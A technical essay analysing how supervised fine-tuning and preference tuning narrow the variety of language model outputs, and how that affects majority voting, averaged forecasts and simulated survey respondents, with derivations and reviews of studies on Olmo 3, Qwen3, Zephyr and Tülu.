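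In an example from outside AI, *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (Dudley and Eisenberg, 2026) found an average error correlation of about 0.60 among forecasts of US COVID-19 cases. At that level, 28 models are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones. The official ensemble of 28 models had 66% of the error of a naive baseline, and the best single model had 67%. The paper somewhat overstates what independence would have achieved, because its illustration divides the typical error by 28. Averaging 28 independent forecasts divides the variance by 28, and so the typical error by only about 5.

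The same formula is valid for repeated samples from one model only when error is measured across questions. With Fortuna and Bertalanič's correlation of 0.906, thirty samples are equivalent to 1.1 independent ones, and teams of thirty did reduce a single sample's error by a median of only 1.7%. The formula doesn't apply to a vote on one question, where 256 samples are 256 independent votes, not the roughly 2.5 that Bay and Yearick's 0.40 would give. Their effective number describes how precisely the samples measure a model's average accuracy on a test, and adding questions improves that precision far more than repeating the same ones.

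### Why disagreement alone doesn't help

It is tempting to conclude that a crowd should disagree as much as possible. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an identity that shows when this is right. For forecasts f₁ to f_N with mean f̄, write each error as

f_i − y = (f_i − f̄) + (f̄ − y).

Square both sides and average over the forecasts. The cross term drops out because deviations from a mean sum to zero. Rearranging gives

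(f̄ − y)² = average of (f_i − y)² − average of (f_i − f̄)².

The error of the average forecast equals the average error of the members minus their disagreement. This identity holds exactly on every question, whether or not the forecasts are independent. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) gives the same algebra for members with unequal weights.

The five rate-cut forecasts used earlier were 62%, 70%, 55%, 73% and 60%. If the cut happens, their average squared error is 0.1340 and their disagreement is 0.0044. Subtracting the disagreement from the average error gives the squared error of the mean forecast, 0.1296. Since disagreement can't be negative, the mean's squared error can never exceed the forecasts' average squared error.

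Disagreement seems to come free in this formula, but usually it doesn't. Consider three pairs of forecasts for an event that happens:

| Forecasts | Average member error | Disagreement | Error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 0.50 and 0.90 | 0.130 | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| 0.60 and 0.86 | 0.090 | 0.017 | 0.073 |

Spreading the first pair apart to make the second raises both disagreement and member error by 0.040, so the pool does not improve. The third pair has the same member error as the first, so here the disagreement does improve the pool. Krogh and Vedelsby accordingly recommend more disagreement "while not increasing individual generalization errors". *LoMETab* (2026), a study of ensembles for tabular data, applies the same test, under which the pool improves only if disagreement grows by more than average member error does.

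Raising the temperature tends to increase disagreement and member error by equal amounts. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised it from 0.4 to 1.0 in four models, the typical spread among samples more than quadrupled, but the error of the pooled estimate changed by about 1% at most. Tuning can do the reverse, reducing both by equal amounts. A fall in disagreement is therefore evidence of a worse average only if member error has fallen by less.

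The identity covers squared error, and *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) extends it to other scoring rules, including the logarithmic score that some forecasting contests use. Voting has no comparable guarantee, and *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles* (2018) warns that a group of classifiers can do worse than its average member. This happened in the voting example, where single samples were right 35% of the time and a vote over unlimited samples was never right.

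### Simulating needs the whole distribution

A simulated survey has to reproduce both the share of people who hold each view and how those views relate to each other and to age, income or party. If 40%, 35% and 25% of a population prefer three housing policies and a model starts with exactly these probabilities, sharpening them by raising each to the 10th power and rescaling gives about 79%, 21% and 1%. The same sharpening left the winner of a large vote unchanged, but here it puts about 39 of every 100 simulated respondents in the wrong category.

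Adding more simulated respondents can't fix this, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the model's own distribution, which is the wrong one. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* makes this point about tuned models, arguing that the failure occurs in each separate call and carries into every total researchers compute from those calls.

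A researcher who compares only the averages of human and simulated answers can miss that the simulated answers vary too little. Suppose people rate a policy from 1 to 5, and the shares are 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%. The mean is 3 and the variance is 1.2. Squaring these shares and rescaling them to sum to 1 leaves the mean at 3 but cuts the variance to 0.62. The *variance ratio*, the variance of the simulated answers divided by that of the human answers, is then 0.51.

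Sharpening can exaggerate differences between groups even when the overall variance is correct, because researchers usually give the model a description of each respondent, and sharpening then acts separately on each type of person. Suppose two parties are equally large, and 60% of one and 40% of the other support a new tax. Sharpening with the 10th power changes these shares to about 98% and 2%. Overall support is still 50% and the variance ratio is exactly 1, but the gap between the parties grows from 20 points to 97, and the correlation between party and opinion rises from 0.20 to 0.97. If a second question has the same pattern and party is the only link between the two, the correlation between the answers rises from 0.04 to 0.93.

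These examples assume the model's distribution was right to begin with. If it included garbled answers, removing them would bring the simulated crowd closer to the real one.

| Technique | What it needs from samples | What sharpening does |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | The correct answer is more common than any single wrong one. | Applied to answers, it keeps the winner and settles the vote sooner. Applied to whole reasoning paths, it can change the winner. |
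| Best-of-n | At least one sample is correct, and the checker can recognize it. | It helps where the correct answer is already the most common and can nearly rule out success where that answer is rare. |
| Averaged forecasts | The mean of the runs is close to the true probability. | It removes noise that averaging would have cancelled anyway, but it can also move the mean. |
| Simulated respondents | The answers match the population in their shares and in how they relate to each other. | It inflates the most common view and can exaggerate differences between groups. |

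## Which stage of training removes the variety

Raising every probability to the same power only roughly imitates preference tuning. In theory, RLHF and DPO narrow a model's outputs far more than this when raters disagree. But researchers who measured models between training stages found that much of the variety can disappear earlier, during supervised fine-tuning, which involves no rater preferences.

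### What the RLHF objective rewards

Consider a prompt with two possible answers, A and B, whose rewards are r_A and r_B. The starting model gives A with probability a, and the unknown is x, the tuned model's probability of giving A. RLHF then maximizes

x × r_A + (1 − x) × r_B − β × [x ln(x / a) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x) / (1 − a))].

The bracket is the KL divergence for two answers. At the maximum, a tiny change in x no longer changes the total, so the derivative is zero:

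r_A − r_B = β × [ln(x / (1 − x)) − ln(a / (1 − a))].

At this point, the reward gained by moving a little more probability to A exactly equals the extra penalty. When a share p of raters prefers A, the reward gap is ln(p / (1 − p)), as before. Substituting it and solving for the tuned model's odds gives

x / (1 − x) = a / (1 − a) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

Each answer's final probability is therefore proportional to its starting probability times p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer that answer. Slocum and colleagues prove this for both RLHF and DPO.

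If the starting model gives A and B equally often, this reduces to the earlier formula, and an 80% majority for A at β = 0.1 becomes odds of 4^10, or about a million to one. Even if the starting model had given A only 1% of the time, the final odds would still be about 10,600 to one in favor of A.

Small majorities also grow, but how much depends on β. The table shows how often the tuned model gives A after an even start.

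| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 52% | 69% | 99.97% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | practically 100% |

The top row corrects an example that Slocum and colleagues use. They argue that if a person has no strong preference between two synonyms, the optimal model will choose one of them nearly every time. But when preferences are exactly even, the formula leaves the starting odds unchanged. Tuning makes the model favor one synonym that heavily only if raters slightly prefer it and β is small enough to magnify that preference.

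With more than two answers, p becomes the share of raters who like that answer best. In the earlier question about income inequality, 55% favored a higher minimum wage, and 20%, 15% and 10% favored the other three policies. If the model started out choosing all four equally often and β were 0.1, a higher minimum wage would make up 99.996% of its samples after tuning. This version also assumes that one set of scores can reproduce every pairwise preference, which is impossible if most raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

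Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty. The penalty favors answers that were likely under the starting model, and it also favors a spread of answers. Since β sets the strength of both effects, a developer who lowers β to gain reward also gives up variety. Their proposed remedy, Soft Preference Learning, weights the two effects separately. But attributing the loss to the penalty seems slightly off, because the penalty is the only part of the objective that resists the narrowing. With β at zero, the best solution would be to give the highest-reward answer every time. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), GX-Chen and colleagues also locate the problem in the objective. Karouzos and colleagues cite that paper for the claim that the objective's target has a single peak by construction.

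The p^(1/β) result holds only if training reaches the optimum, raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and the reward model learns exactly how raters split between two answers. In practice, raters seldom see the same two answers twice, so the reward model has to infer the split from similar pairs.

One experiment by Slocum and colleagues isolates the effect of DPO. They applied DPO to a Mistral 7B model that had been through supervised fine-tuning only, and compared the probabilities it gave to the options in multiple-choice tests before and after. After DPO, the model's confidence was a much worse guide to its accuracy, as expected if training had pushed its probabilities towards the extremes. This supports the direction of the theory but not the million-to-one odds, and the experiment covers only the choice of a single letter.

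Slocum and colleagues also looked at 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative, in which a DPO model kept repeating the same name, gender and family relationship. This is weaker evidence than their other example because they compared the stories with the output of their own method rather than with that of the model before DPO, so we can't tell how much of the repetition DPO added.

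### Raters who favor familiar text

The formula requires that raters tend to prefer the same answer. *Verbalized Sampling* reports a preference for familiar text, which it calls *typicality bias*. This bias could make raters favor the same answer even when two are equally good.

Even a very weak bias among raters could matter. Suppose the starting model uses phrasing A twice as often as phrasing B, and 51.7% of raters prefer A, which is odds of 2^0.1, or about 1.07 to one. A developer would hardly notice this preference in the data. At β = 0.1, the optimum doubles the starting odds, making A four times as common as B. At β = 0.01, A becomes 2,048 times as common.

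This account goes beyond the result on majorities by predicting that tuning will exaggerate the model's existing habits where raters have no real opinion. The main evidence comes from human ratings. When raters had marked answers as equally correct, they tended to find more helpful the one to which a base model assigned a higher probability. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) also cites a measurement from *Verbalized Sampling* in which a diversity score fell from 20.8% to 10.8% after DPO. That fall fits the account but would also fit others, since DPO would narrow the answers whatever caused the raters' preference.

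### Thirteen versions of Olmo 3

The most detailed evidence on where variety disappears comes from Karouzos and colleagues, who tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, each with 7 billion parameters. One is the base model. The others belong to three lines of training:

- *Think* models reason at length before answering. Their developers fine-tuned them on about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then applied DPO with about 200,000 preference pairs and finished with verifiable rewards.
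- *Instruct* models answer directly. They went through the same three kinds of training, but with fine-tuning examples from a wider range of sources, including several of OpenAI's GPT models, and about 260,000 preference pairs.
- *RL-Zero* models skip supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Six of them received reinforcement learning straight after base training.

The 15 tasks included math, programming, summaries, short stories and questions on contested topics, most with 500 prompts each. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and kept only the final answers, without any reasoning. An embedding model turned each answer into a list of numbers, placing texts with similar meanings close together. *Semantic diversity* is the average distance between pairs of answers, and a score of 0 means that all 16 say essentially the same thing.

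The base model scored 0.32 on average. The next table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over the tasks.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Almost all of Think's loss of variety came before DPO began, so preference tuning is not always the main cause.

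The Instruct row needs more care because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, not the base model. The Think model had only 38% of the base model's variety left. The broader Instruct data raised this to 62%, DPO lowered it to 39%, and reinforcement learning left it at 34%. The "38% loss" from fine-tuning therefore combines a 62% loss in the Think model with a partial recovery in Instruct.

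DPO removed about 37% of the variety that Instruct still had, compared with about 11% for Think, so preference tuning can narrow a model's answers considerably when they still vary. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO has little effect when the preferred and rejected answers are both already close to the model's usual one.

It is also unclear why variety recovered. The wider range of sources may be responsible, or, as Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge, almost any retraining on different data might make an overly uniform model more varied. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train Instruct from the base model on the same examples. Until then, their advice to avoid fine-tuning on the output of only one or two models is plausible but untested.

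The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On CRUXEval, which tests whether a model can work out what a short program does, Instruct's variety was 0.218 after supervised fine-tuning, not far below the base model's 0.239. DPO cut it to 0.068. On the grade-school problems in GSM8K, DPO raised variety from 0.105 to 0.141, and reinforcement learning then cut it to 0.078. A result from one task is therefore poor evidence about which stage removes the most variety in general.

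Supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model even without ratings from people. If the training examples all treat a kind of question in much the same way, the model learns to do so too. But preference tuning may still have contributed indirectly to Think's loss, because Think may have copied narrowness that preference tuning had created in its two teachers. Both were themselves tuned models, and DeepSeek-R1's final stage included preference reward models. Karouzos and colleagues did not measure the teachers' variety, so the 62% shows where the loss entered Olmo 3 but not whether it came from the teachers.

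### Reinforcement learning without preferences

Most of the RL-Zero models, which skipped supervised fine-tuning and DPO, behaved much like the base model. On GSM8K, they answered between 50% and 61% of problems correctly at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. An AI judge that compared their stories with the base model's was split almost evenly. Much of the variety they kept is therefore the base model's own, so RL-Zero is weak evidence that a developer can keep nearly all of a model's variety by skipping those two stages.

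One RL-Zero model is a partial exception. After longer training on code, it solved about two-thirds of the programming problems in HumanEval on the first attempt, while the base model solved fewer than a fifth. Its answers were slightly more varied overall than the base model's, although its correct programs were more alike. A model can therefore improve a lot at a task without its answers becoming more uniform overall.

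These models were trained without a KL penalty, which may seem surprising after the derivation above, but their rewards differ from those used in preference tuning. A program that checks answers gives every correct one the same score, so the objective does not favor one correct answer over another. A reward model trained on preferences almost never gives two answers exactly the same score, and a small β magnifies even small differences.

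How much variety remained also seemed to depend on the kind of check used in training. The model trained to follow checkable instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, and the one with shorter training on code kept 88%. None of the Olmo 3 lines applies DPO directly to the base model, which would be the cleanest test of what preference tuning does by itself.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether Think's answers were uniform because the model reasons before answering. They inserted an empty reasoning section so that the model would answer at once. Variety hardly changed on most tasks, while accuracy fell by 8 to 32 points on the math, programming and instruction tasks they list. They conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights and that switching off reasoning doesn't recover variety on any task.

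The claim that removing reasoning restores no variety is too strong, given the paper's own figures for summaries. When the finished Think model summarized Reddit posts without reasoning, its variety rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also became worse, with an AI judge preferring them to the reference summaries about 13% of the time, down from 38%. Some of the recovered variety may therefore consist of bad summaries.

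The choice of temperature is a smaller concern. Olmo's developers recommend a temperature of 1 for the base model, and using 0.6 instead reduced its semantic diversity by about 11%. If anything, this makes the later models' losses look smaller than they would with each model's recommended settings.

### Different words, similar meanings

A set of answers can vary in wording while repeating the same idea. For example, sixteen stories may all be about estranged sisters who reconcile at a funeral, yet have hardly a sentence in common.

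Karouzos and colleagues measured lexical diversity separately by counting the distinct words and short phrases in each set of answers and adjusting for length. On story prompts, lexical diversity rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in Think, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Judged by wording alone, post-training would have seemed to make the stories more varied.

They also estimated how many distinct meanings each set of 16 answers effectively contained. The average fell from about 3.4 in the base model to 1.8 in the final models. It fell from 6.9 to 2.6 for stories and from 2.1 to 1.3 for GSM8K solutions in Think. This estimate is easier to interpret than the distance score, but it isn't independent confirmation because it uses the same embeddings.

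Another measure shows a smaller loss of variety. Karouzos and colleagues used a classifier to judge whether pairs of answers imply or contradict each other, with scores above 1 meaning that contradiction outweighs implication. On PRISM, a set of prompts about values and contested topics, Think lost 78% of its semantic diversity, but its contradiction score fell only from 1.09 to 1.04. Instruct's fell to 0.95. Think's answers became more alike but still contradicted each other about as often as before. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether those contradictions reflect a range of views or just inconsistency.

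A 62% fall in semantic diversity does not mean that votes or survey answers became 62% more uniform. A vote on a math problem counts only the final number, and a simulated survey usually records only the chosen option. Two long answers can have similar embeddings and still end in different numbers.

### Narrower choices at each word

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, approach variety from the level of single tokens. Their *branching factor* is the effective number of choices a model has at each step:

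branching factor = exp(average entropy per token),

where the entropy of one choice is −Σ p ln p, summed over the possible next tokens. If a model always chose evenly among four tokens, its branching factor would be 4. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, it would be about 2.8, and with only one possible continuation it would be 1.

Yang and colleagues drew 50 answers per prompt from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models at a temperature of 1, leaving out the least likely tokens at each step. The branching factor was typically two to five times as high in the base models as in the tuned ones. The difference was largest at the start of an answer, where the branching factor could be 12 in a base model and 1.2 in a tuned one. The branching factor also tended to fall as an answer grew longer, in both base and tuned models, so comparisons have to allow for length.

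Small differences per token compound quickly. At a constant branching factor of 4.05, a model has about 1.2 million effective ways to write ten tokens, compared with about 5,100 at 2.35. The measure doesn't account for meaning, so many of the sequences it counts would differ only in phrasing.

Yang and colleagues suspect that much of the narrowing caused by tuning comes from the opening words of an answer. To test this, they had the base version of Llama 3 70B write answers, with a small tuned model supplying a word whenever the base model was unsure. The small model supplied most of these words early in the answer, and the base model's branching factor then fell. This suggests that the base model could already answer in the narrower ways and only needed to be steered towards them. The result agrees with what Lake and colleagues found when they used examples to make a base model imitate a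 chat model. It also helps explain how supervised fine-tuning can remove so much variety, since teaching a model to begin in a standard way may determine much of what follows.

### A large gap in Qwen3, and how to count it

Liu, an independent researcher, reports a large difference between the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba. Each version answered 200 questions from TruthfulQA ten times. The base model's ten answers to a question formed 9.26 clusters on average, and the tuned model's formed 3.58. All ten of the tuned model's answers fell into a single cluster on 28.5% of questions, compared with 1% for the base model.

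These clusters are based on overlapping spelling rather than meaning. Liu divided each answer into pairs of neighboring characters and joined two answers if they shared at least 40% of all the pairs found in either. Two answers that express the same idea in different words can therefore end up in separate clusters, while two nearly identical sentences can end up together even if a "not" in one reverses its meaning. The method can also place two dissimilar answers in one cluster because each resembles a third.

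The fall from 9.26 to 3.58 is also hard to interpret because it applies to very short answers. Liu stopped each answer after 40 tokens, which leaves little room for differences. On 50 of the questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens increased the tuned model's average from 3.02 clusters to 8.30. Some difference remained, since the tuned model still gave ten answers in one cluster on 8% of questions and the base model did so on almost none.

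Methods that try to measure meaning don't settle the question. When Liu grouped the tuned model's answers by whether they implied each other, the average was 4.7 to 5.4 clusters, depending on the classifier. Grouping by embeddings left 79% of a larger set of questions with only one cluster, compared with 40% under the spelling method. In a check on another model, two embedding systems both found a single cluster for most questions, but their cluster counts for individual questions had a correlation of only 0.033. This low correlation suggests that the two systems disagree about which questions lack variety, although Liu treats the result as independent confirmation.

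Liu also ran compressed versions of the models. In a test of Mistral 7B on 30 questions, moving from 4-bit to 8-bit precision cut the share of single-cluster questions from 63% to 27% at one similarity threshold and made no difference at a stricter one. Both Qwen3 models used the same compression, so it probably doesn't account for the whole gap between them. The comparison is reasonable evidence that Qwen's post-training made short answers more uniform, but it can't show which stage was responsible because Qwen's developers haven't released the models from the intermediate stages.

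### Other models measured between stages

Liu did find some model families with the necessary intermediate versions, as did Yang and colleagues. Yang and colleagues measured the branching factor on story prompts for the first three rows below. Liu counted spelling clusters among ten answers to TruthfulQA questions for the last two rows.

| Models | Change at supervised fine-tuning | Change at preference tuning |
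|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | −42.3% | −20.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B | −14.9% | −25.6% |
| RLHFlow and OpenRLHF models | 4.05 to 2.35 | 2.35 to 2.17 |
| Zephyr 7B | 9.28 to 8.63 | 8.63 to 8.01 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 9.46 to 9.02 | 9.02 to 9.31 (includes verifiable rewards) |

The larger loss of variety comes at supervised fine-tuning in some model families and at preference tuning in others. The stage differs even between the two sizes of OLMo 2. In the third row, DPO and PPO, a standard algorithm for RLHF, both ended at 2.17, which suggests that the choice between them matters less than the fine-tuning that came before. A version of DPO that repeatedly collects preferences on the model's newest answers avoided part of the loss.

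Liu nevertheless attributes the collapse to DPO, not supervised fine-tuning. For Zephyr, the evidence is the share of the 200 questions with a single cluster, which rose from 0% (none) in the base model to 1.5% (three) after fine-tuning and 4% (eight) after DPO. But the average number of clusters fell by almost the same amount in each stage, and in Tülu 3 it rose after the later training.

In Liu's token-level results for Zephyr, average entropy fell from 1.175 in the base model to 1.055 after fine-tuning and 0.776 after DPO, or roughly 3.2, 2.9 and 2.2 effective choices per token. DPO therefore reduced the variety of next-token choices more than fine-tuning did, even though the two stages had similar effects on the clusters.

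Zephyr also provides a rough check on the theory. Its developers trained it with β = 0.1, the value at which a four-to-one majority among raters should become a million to one. After DPO, ten answers still formed about eight clusters, and two-thirds of the base model's token entropy remained. Some variety could remain even at the theoretical optimum, because many wordings can earn the same reward. But a model close to that optimum would probably have much less uncertainty left, so Zephyr's training seems to have stopped well short of it.

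## Majority voting with tuned models

Preference tuning weakens majority voting only if the answers it made rare would have changed the winner. This requires the correct answer to have been in the lead before tuning, or close enough that a vote over a few samples could have picked it.

### Smaller gains from a higher start

Karouzos and colleagues found that, with one sample per problem, the Olmo 3 base model solved 56% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K and the finished Think model solved 93%. A vote over 16 samples raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points, to 80%, and Think's by only 0.4 points. Think had much less room to improve, and a single answer from it was still much more accurate than the base model's vote. Think reasons at length before each answer, though, so taking one sample from it instead of 16 from the base model saves less computation than the sample counts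 suggest.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four tasks.

| Task | Base, one sample | Base, vote of 16 | Think, one sample | Instruct, one sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56 | 80 | 93 | 80 |
| MATH-Algebra | 50 | 59 | 77 | 71 |
| MATH-Geometry | 21 | 25 | 51 | 43 |
| CRUXEval | 16 | 36 | 16 | 18 |

Instruct only ties with the base model's vote on GSM8K, but it gains more from voting than Think does, reaching 87.6% with 16 samples.

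CRUXEval, the test of what short programs do, is the exception, because the base model's vote beats both the tuned models' single answers and their votes (29% for Think and 21% for Instruct). But the tuned models' scores look odd. Think scores higher with its reasoning suppressed (28%) than with it (16%). Instruct fell from 33% to 18% in its last training stage, although at least one of its 16 samples was still right on 76% of the problems. Trouble with the answer format could produce this pattern, so the base model's win is weak evidence that tuning harmed voting.

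### Comparisons at equal accuracy

A model that is already right 93% of the time can gain at most seven points, so a fairer test compares models that start with similar accuracy. On MATH-Algebra, Karouzos and colleagues compared two models with about 49% accuracy: RL-Zero-Math, which went straight from base training to reinforcement learning on math, and Think with its reasoning suppressed. Voting added 15 points to RL-Zero-Math and 7 to Think, and RL-Zero-Math's correct answers were about twice as varied. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that variety among correct answers determines how much a model gains from repeated sampling.

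The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety. Think's developers trained it to reason before answering, so suppressing the reasoning puts it in a situation its training did not cover. At least one of its 16 samples was right on 68% of the problems, compared with 79% for RL-Zero-Math. Since a vote can't pick an answer that no sample contains, voting could raise Think's score by at most about 20 points and RL-Zero-Math's by about 30.

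The base model is a better control. It started at 50%, and its correct answers were as varied as RL-Zero-Math's (both scored 0.119 for semantic diversity, against 0.055 for Think without reasoning). If that variety determined the gain from voting, the base model should also have gained about 15 points. It gained 9.4, which is closer to Think's result. On MATH-Geometry, the base model rose from 20.5% to 24.6%. Think without reasoning rose slightly more, from about 20% to 25.5%, although the base model's correct answers were more than twice as varied.

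Variety among correct solutions can't directly help a majority vote, because they all count toward the same answer. It may sometimes go along with wrong answers being scattered, which does help.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of preference tuning. Karouzos and colleagues made a better comparison on CRUXEval, scoring the models just before and just after DPO. Single-answer accuracy hardly changed. The figures are percentages.

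| Model | One sample before DPO | Vote before DPO | One sample after DPO | Vote after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 32.4 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 40.0 |
| Think | 19.2 | 28.2 | 17.4 | 26.5 |
| Think, reasoning suppressed | 26.3 | 47.5 | 27.0 | 44.2 |

In Instruct and in Think without reasoning, DPO left single answers about as accurate as before but lowered majority-vote accuracy by more than three points. In Think with its normal reasoning, the vote fell by no more than single-answer accuracy did. The first two results are the study's most direct evidence that preference tuning can weaken a vote, but the evidence is slight. A difference of 3.5 points amounts to about 17 of 500 problems, on a test where the tuned models behave strangely. The drop is also small relative to the loss of variety, since DPO removed more than two-thirds of Instruct's semantic diversity on this task. On GSM8K,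 DPO raised Instruct's vote from 84.4% to 86.4%.

### Removed errors and narrower solutions

Karouzos and colleagues separated genuine narrowing from the removal of errors by measuring semantic diversity both among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones. On GSM8K, for example, diversity among all answers fell by 0.121, from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in Think. Among correct answers it fell by 0.085, from 0.135 to 0.050, so genuine narrowing accounts for 70% of the total drop.

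The published shares of genuine narrowing range from under 10% on HumanEval to 83% on formatting instructions. The share calculated from the GSM8K averages is 70%, above the 57% to 64% published for math. The same calculation for Think on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, gives 65% instead of the published 38%. The shares evidently depend on the averaging method, so they are more useful for ranking tasks than as exact proportions. The correct-only score also leaves out any problem with fewer than two correct samples, which means a weaker model's score comes from a smaller and probably easier set of problems.

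On math problems, neither part of the split necessarily hurts voting. A vote can fail when wrong answers agree with one another, and the split doesn't measure that agreement.

### Wrong answers that agree with each other

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured this agreement directly. The study takes two random wrong samples for the same problem and calculates the chance that they give the same answer. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give answer a, that chance is

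Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

If four of six wrong samples answer 12 and the other two answer 15, the share of ordered pairs of wrong samples that agree is (12 + 2) / 30, or 0.47. If all six gave different answers, the share would be zero.

Qwen3 models can answer with or without long reasoning using the same weights, so Althoubi compared each model with itself. Two sizes of Qwen3 answered each problem from five tests eight times. Reasoning made wrong answers more likely to match in all ten comparisons, with a median increase of 0.13. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the chance of a match rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model, and its number of distinct answers fell from 522 to 339. The increase was almost as large when Althoubi counted only problems on which both modes produced at least two errors, so it isn't just because the errors made with reasoning are on harder problems.

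Relative to the room for improvement, voting helped at least as much with reasoning as without it on these tests. Across eight model configurations on MATH-500, eight votes added 1.1 points with reasoning and 3.5 points without, but the reasoning models were already right about 95% of the time. Voting closed 25.0% of the gap to 100% accuracy with reasoning and 24.9% without. On the other four tests, it closed 16% of the gap with reasoning and 9% without.

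Reasoning also made the models right more often, which left fewer problems where shared errors could outvote the correct answer. In Qwen3, the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell from 37% to 14%. On such problems, voting still found the correct answer 9.8% of the time in reasoning models and 14.4% in non-reasoning models. That difference fits the idea that concentrated errors hurt voting, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10).

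Preference tuning can't explain why Qwen3's errors agree more when it reasons, because both modes use the same weights. Earlier training may have taught the model to reason its way to the same mistake, but comparing the modes can't show which stage did so. The figures also come from fairly small open models and only eight votes, so they may not carry over to the strongest commercial systems.

### Questions on which the favorite answer is wrong

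On a hard test, voting can make a correct answer less likely on most questions and still raise average accuracy. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples from two small tuned models for each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Voting reduced the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama 3 8B, but average accuracy rose from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

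These results are compatible because the gains are larger than the losses. If a model gives the correct answer in 30% of samples and one wrong answer in 45%, a large vote cuts the chance of success from 30% to almost zero. If the correct answer appears in 40% of samples and no other appears in more than 30%, the vote gains about 60 points, enough to offset two such losses. More votes improve accuracy on a single question only if the correct answer is the most common one, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that accuracy improves steadily with the number of votes.

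Bahuguna tested only tuned models, so the study can't show whether tuning made the wrong answers the most common ones. The comparison by Karouzos and colleagues on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, gives some indication. Voting lowered accuracy from 8.6% to 6.9% for Think, from 8.1% to 8.0% for Instruct, and from 10.0% to 8.6% for the base model. The drops are small, at most about 14 of 817 questions, but the base model lost nearly as much as Think and more than Instruct. The misconceptions were therefore common enough to make voting less accurate before any post-training.

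Voting also does little to help a model recall a fact it rarely produces. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) asked three tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters factual questions and told them to answer without reasoning. Voting over 32 samples gave only marginal gains, and using 8, 16 or 64 instead made no meaningful difference.

The correct answers often appeared in a small share of the samples. After further reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward, pass@1 and pass@2 were about as high as pass@16 and pass@32 had been before. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, rose from 30% to 46%. The training had turned rare correct answers into the most common ones, which no amount of voting could have done. DPO on pairs of correct and common wrong answers left accuracy almost unchanged, at 30.5%. Yang, Zang and colleagues did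 not test untuned base models, so it is unclear whether earlier tuning had made the correct answers rare.

### What unanimity is worth

People who use majority voting often treat agreement among samples as a sign that the answer is right. Preference tuning can make agreement a less reliable sign, even if the same answer still wins the vote on every question.

Suppose a model's most common answer is correct on 70% of questions. That answer appears in 80% of samples when it is correct and 50% when it is wrong. Five samples will then agree unanimously on about 24% of questions, and the unanimous answer will be right 96% of the time. Now suppose training doesn't change the most common answer to any question, but raises the 80% to 99% and the 50% to 95%. Five samples will then agree on 90% of questions, but the unanimous answer will be right only 74% of the time, barely above the 70% accuracy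 across all questions. Disagreement is still a useful warning, because the model's most common answer is wrong on about two-thirds of the questions where the samples disagree.

Liu's TruthfulQA results include an extreme version of this. On 40% of questions, all ten samples fell into one cluster. Agreement was the same for all of these questions, so it couldn't rank them and its AUROC was necessarily 0.500. AUROC is the chance that a signal ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance level. Token probabilities were still slightly informative on these questions, with an AUROC of 0.603.

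The loss is much smaller on math. Althoubi reports an AUROC of 0.918 for agreement in the smaller Qwen3 model on MATH-500 with reasoning on, and 0.952 with it off. On the other tests, the figures were 0.805 and 0.869. Agreement is still a good signal in a tuned reasoning model, but slightly worse than in the same model with reasoning off.

Majority voting can fail badly on hard science questions. Bahuguna found that on the questions where samples agreed most, the majority answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5 and 28.6% for Llama 3, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Llama 3 did worse on these questions than on those where its samples agreed least. Althoubi argues that reasoning causes such failures by concentrating errors, but Bahuguna's models were not reasoning models, so their failures must have another cause.

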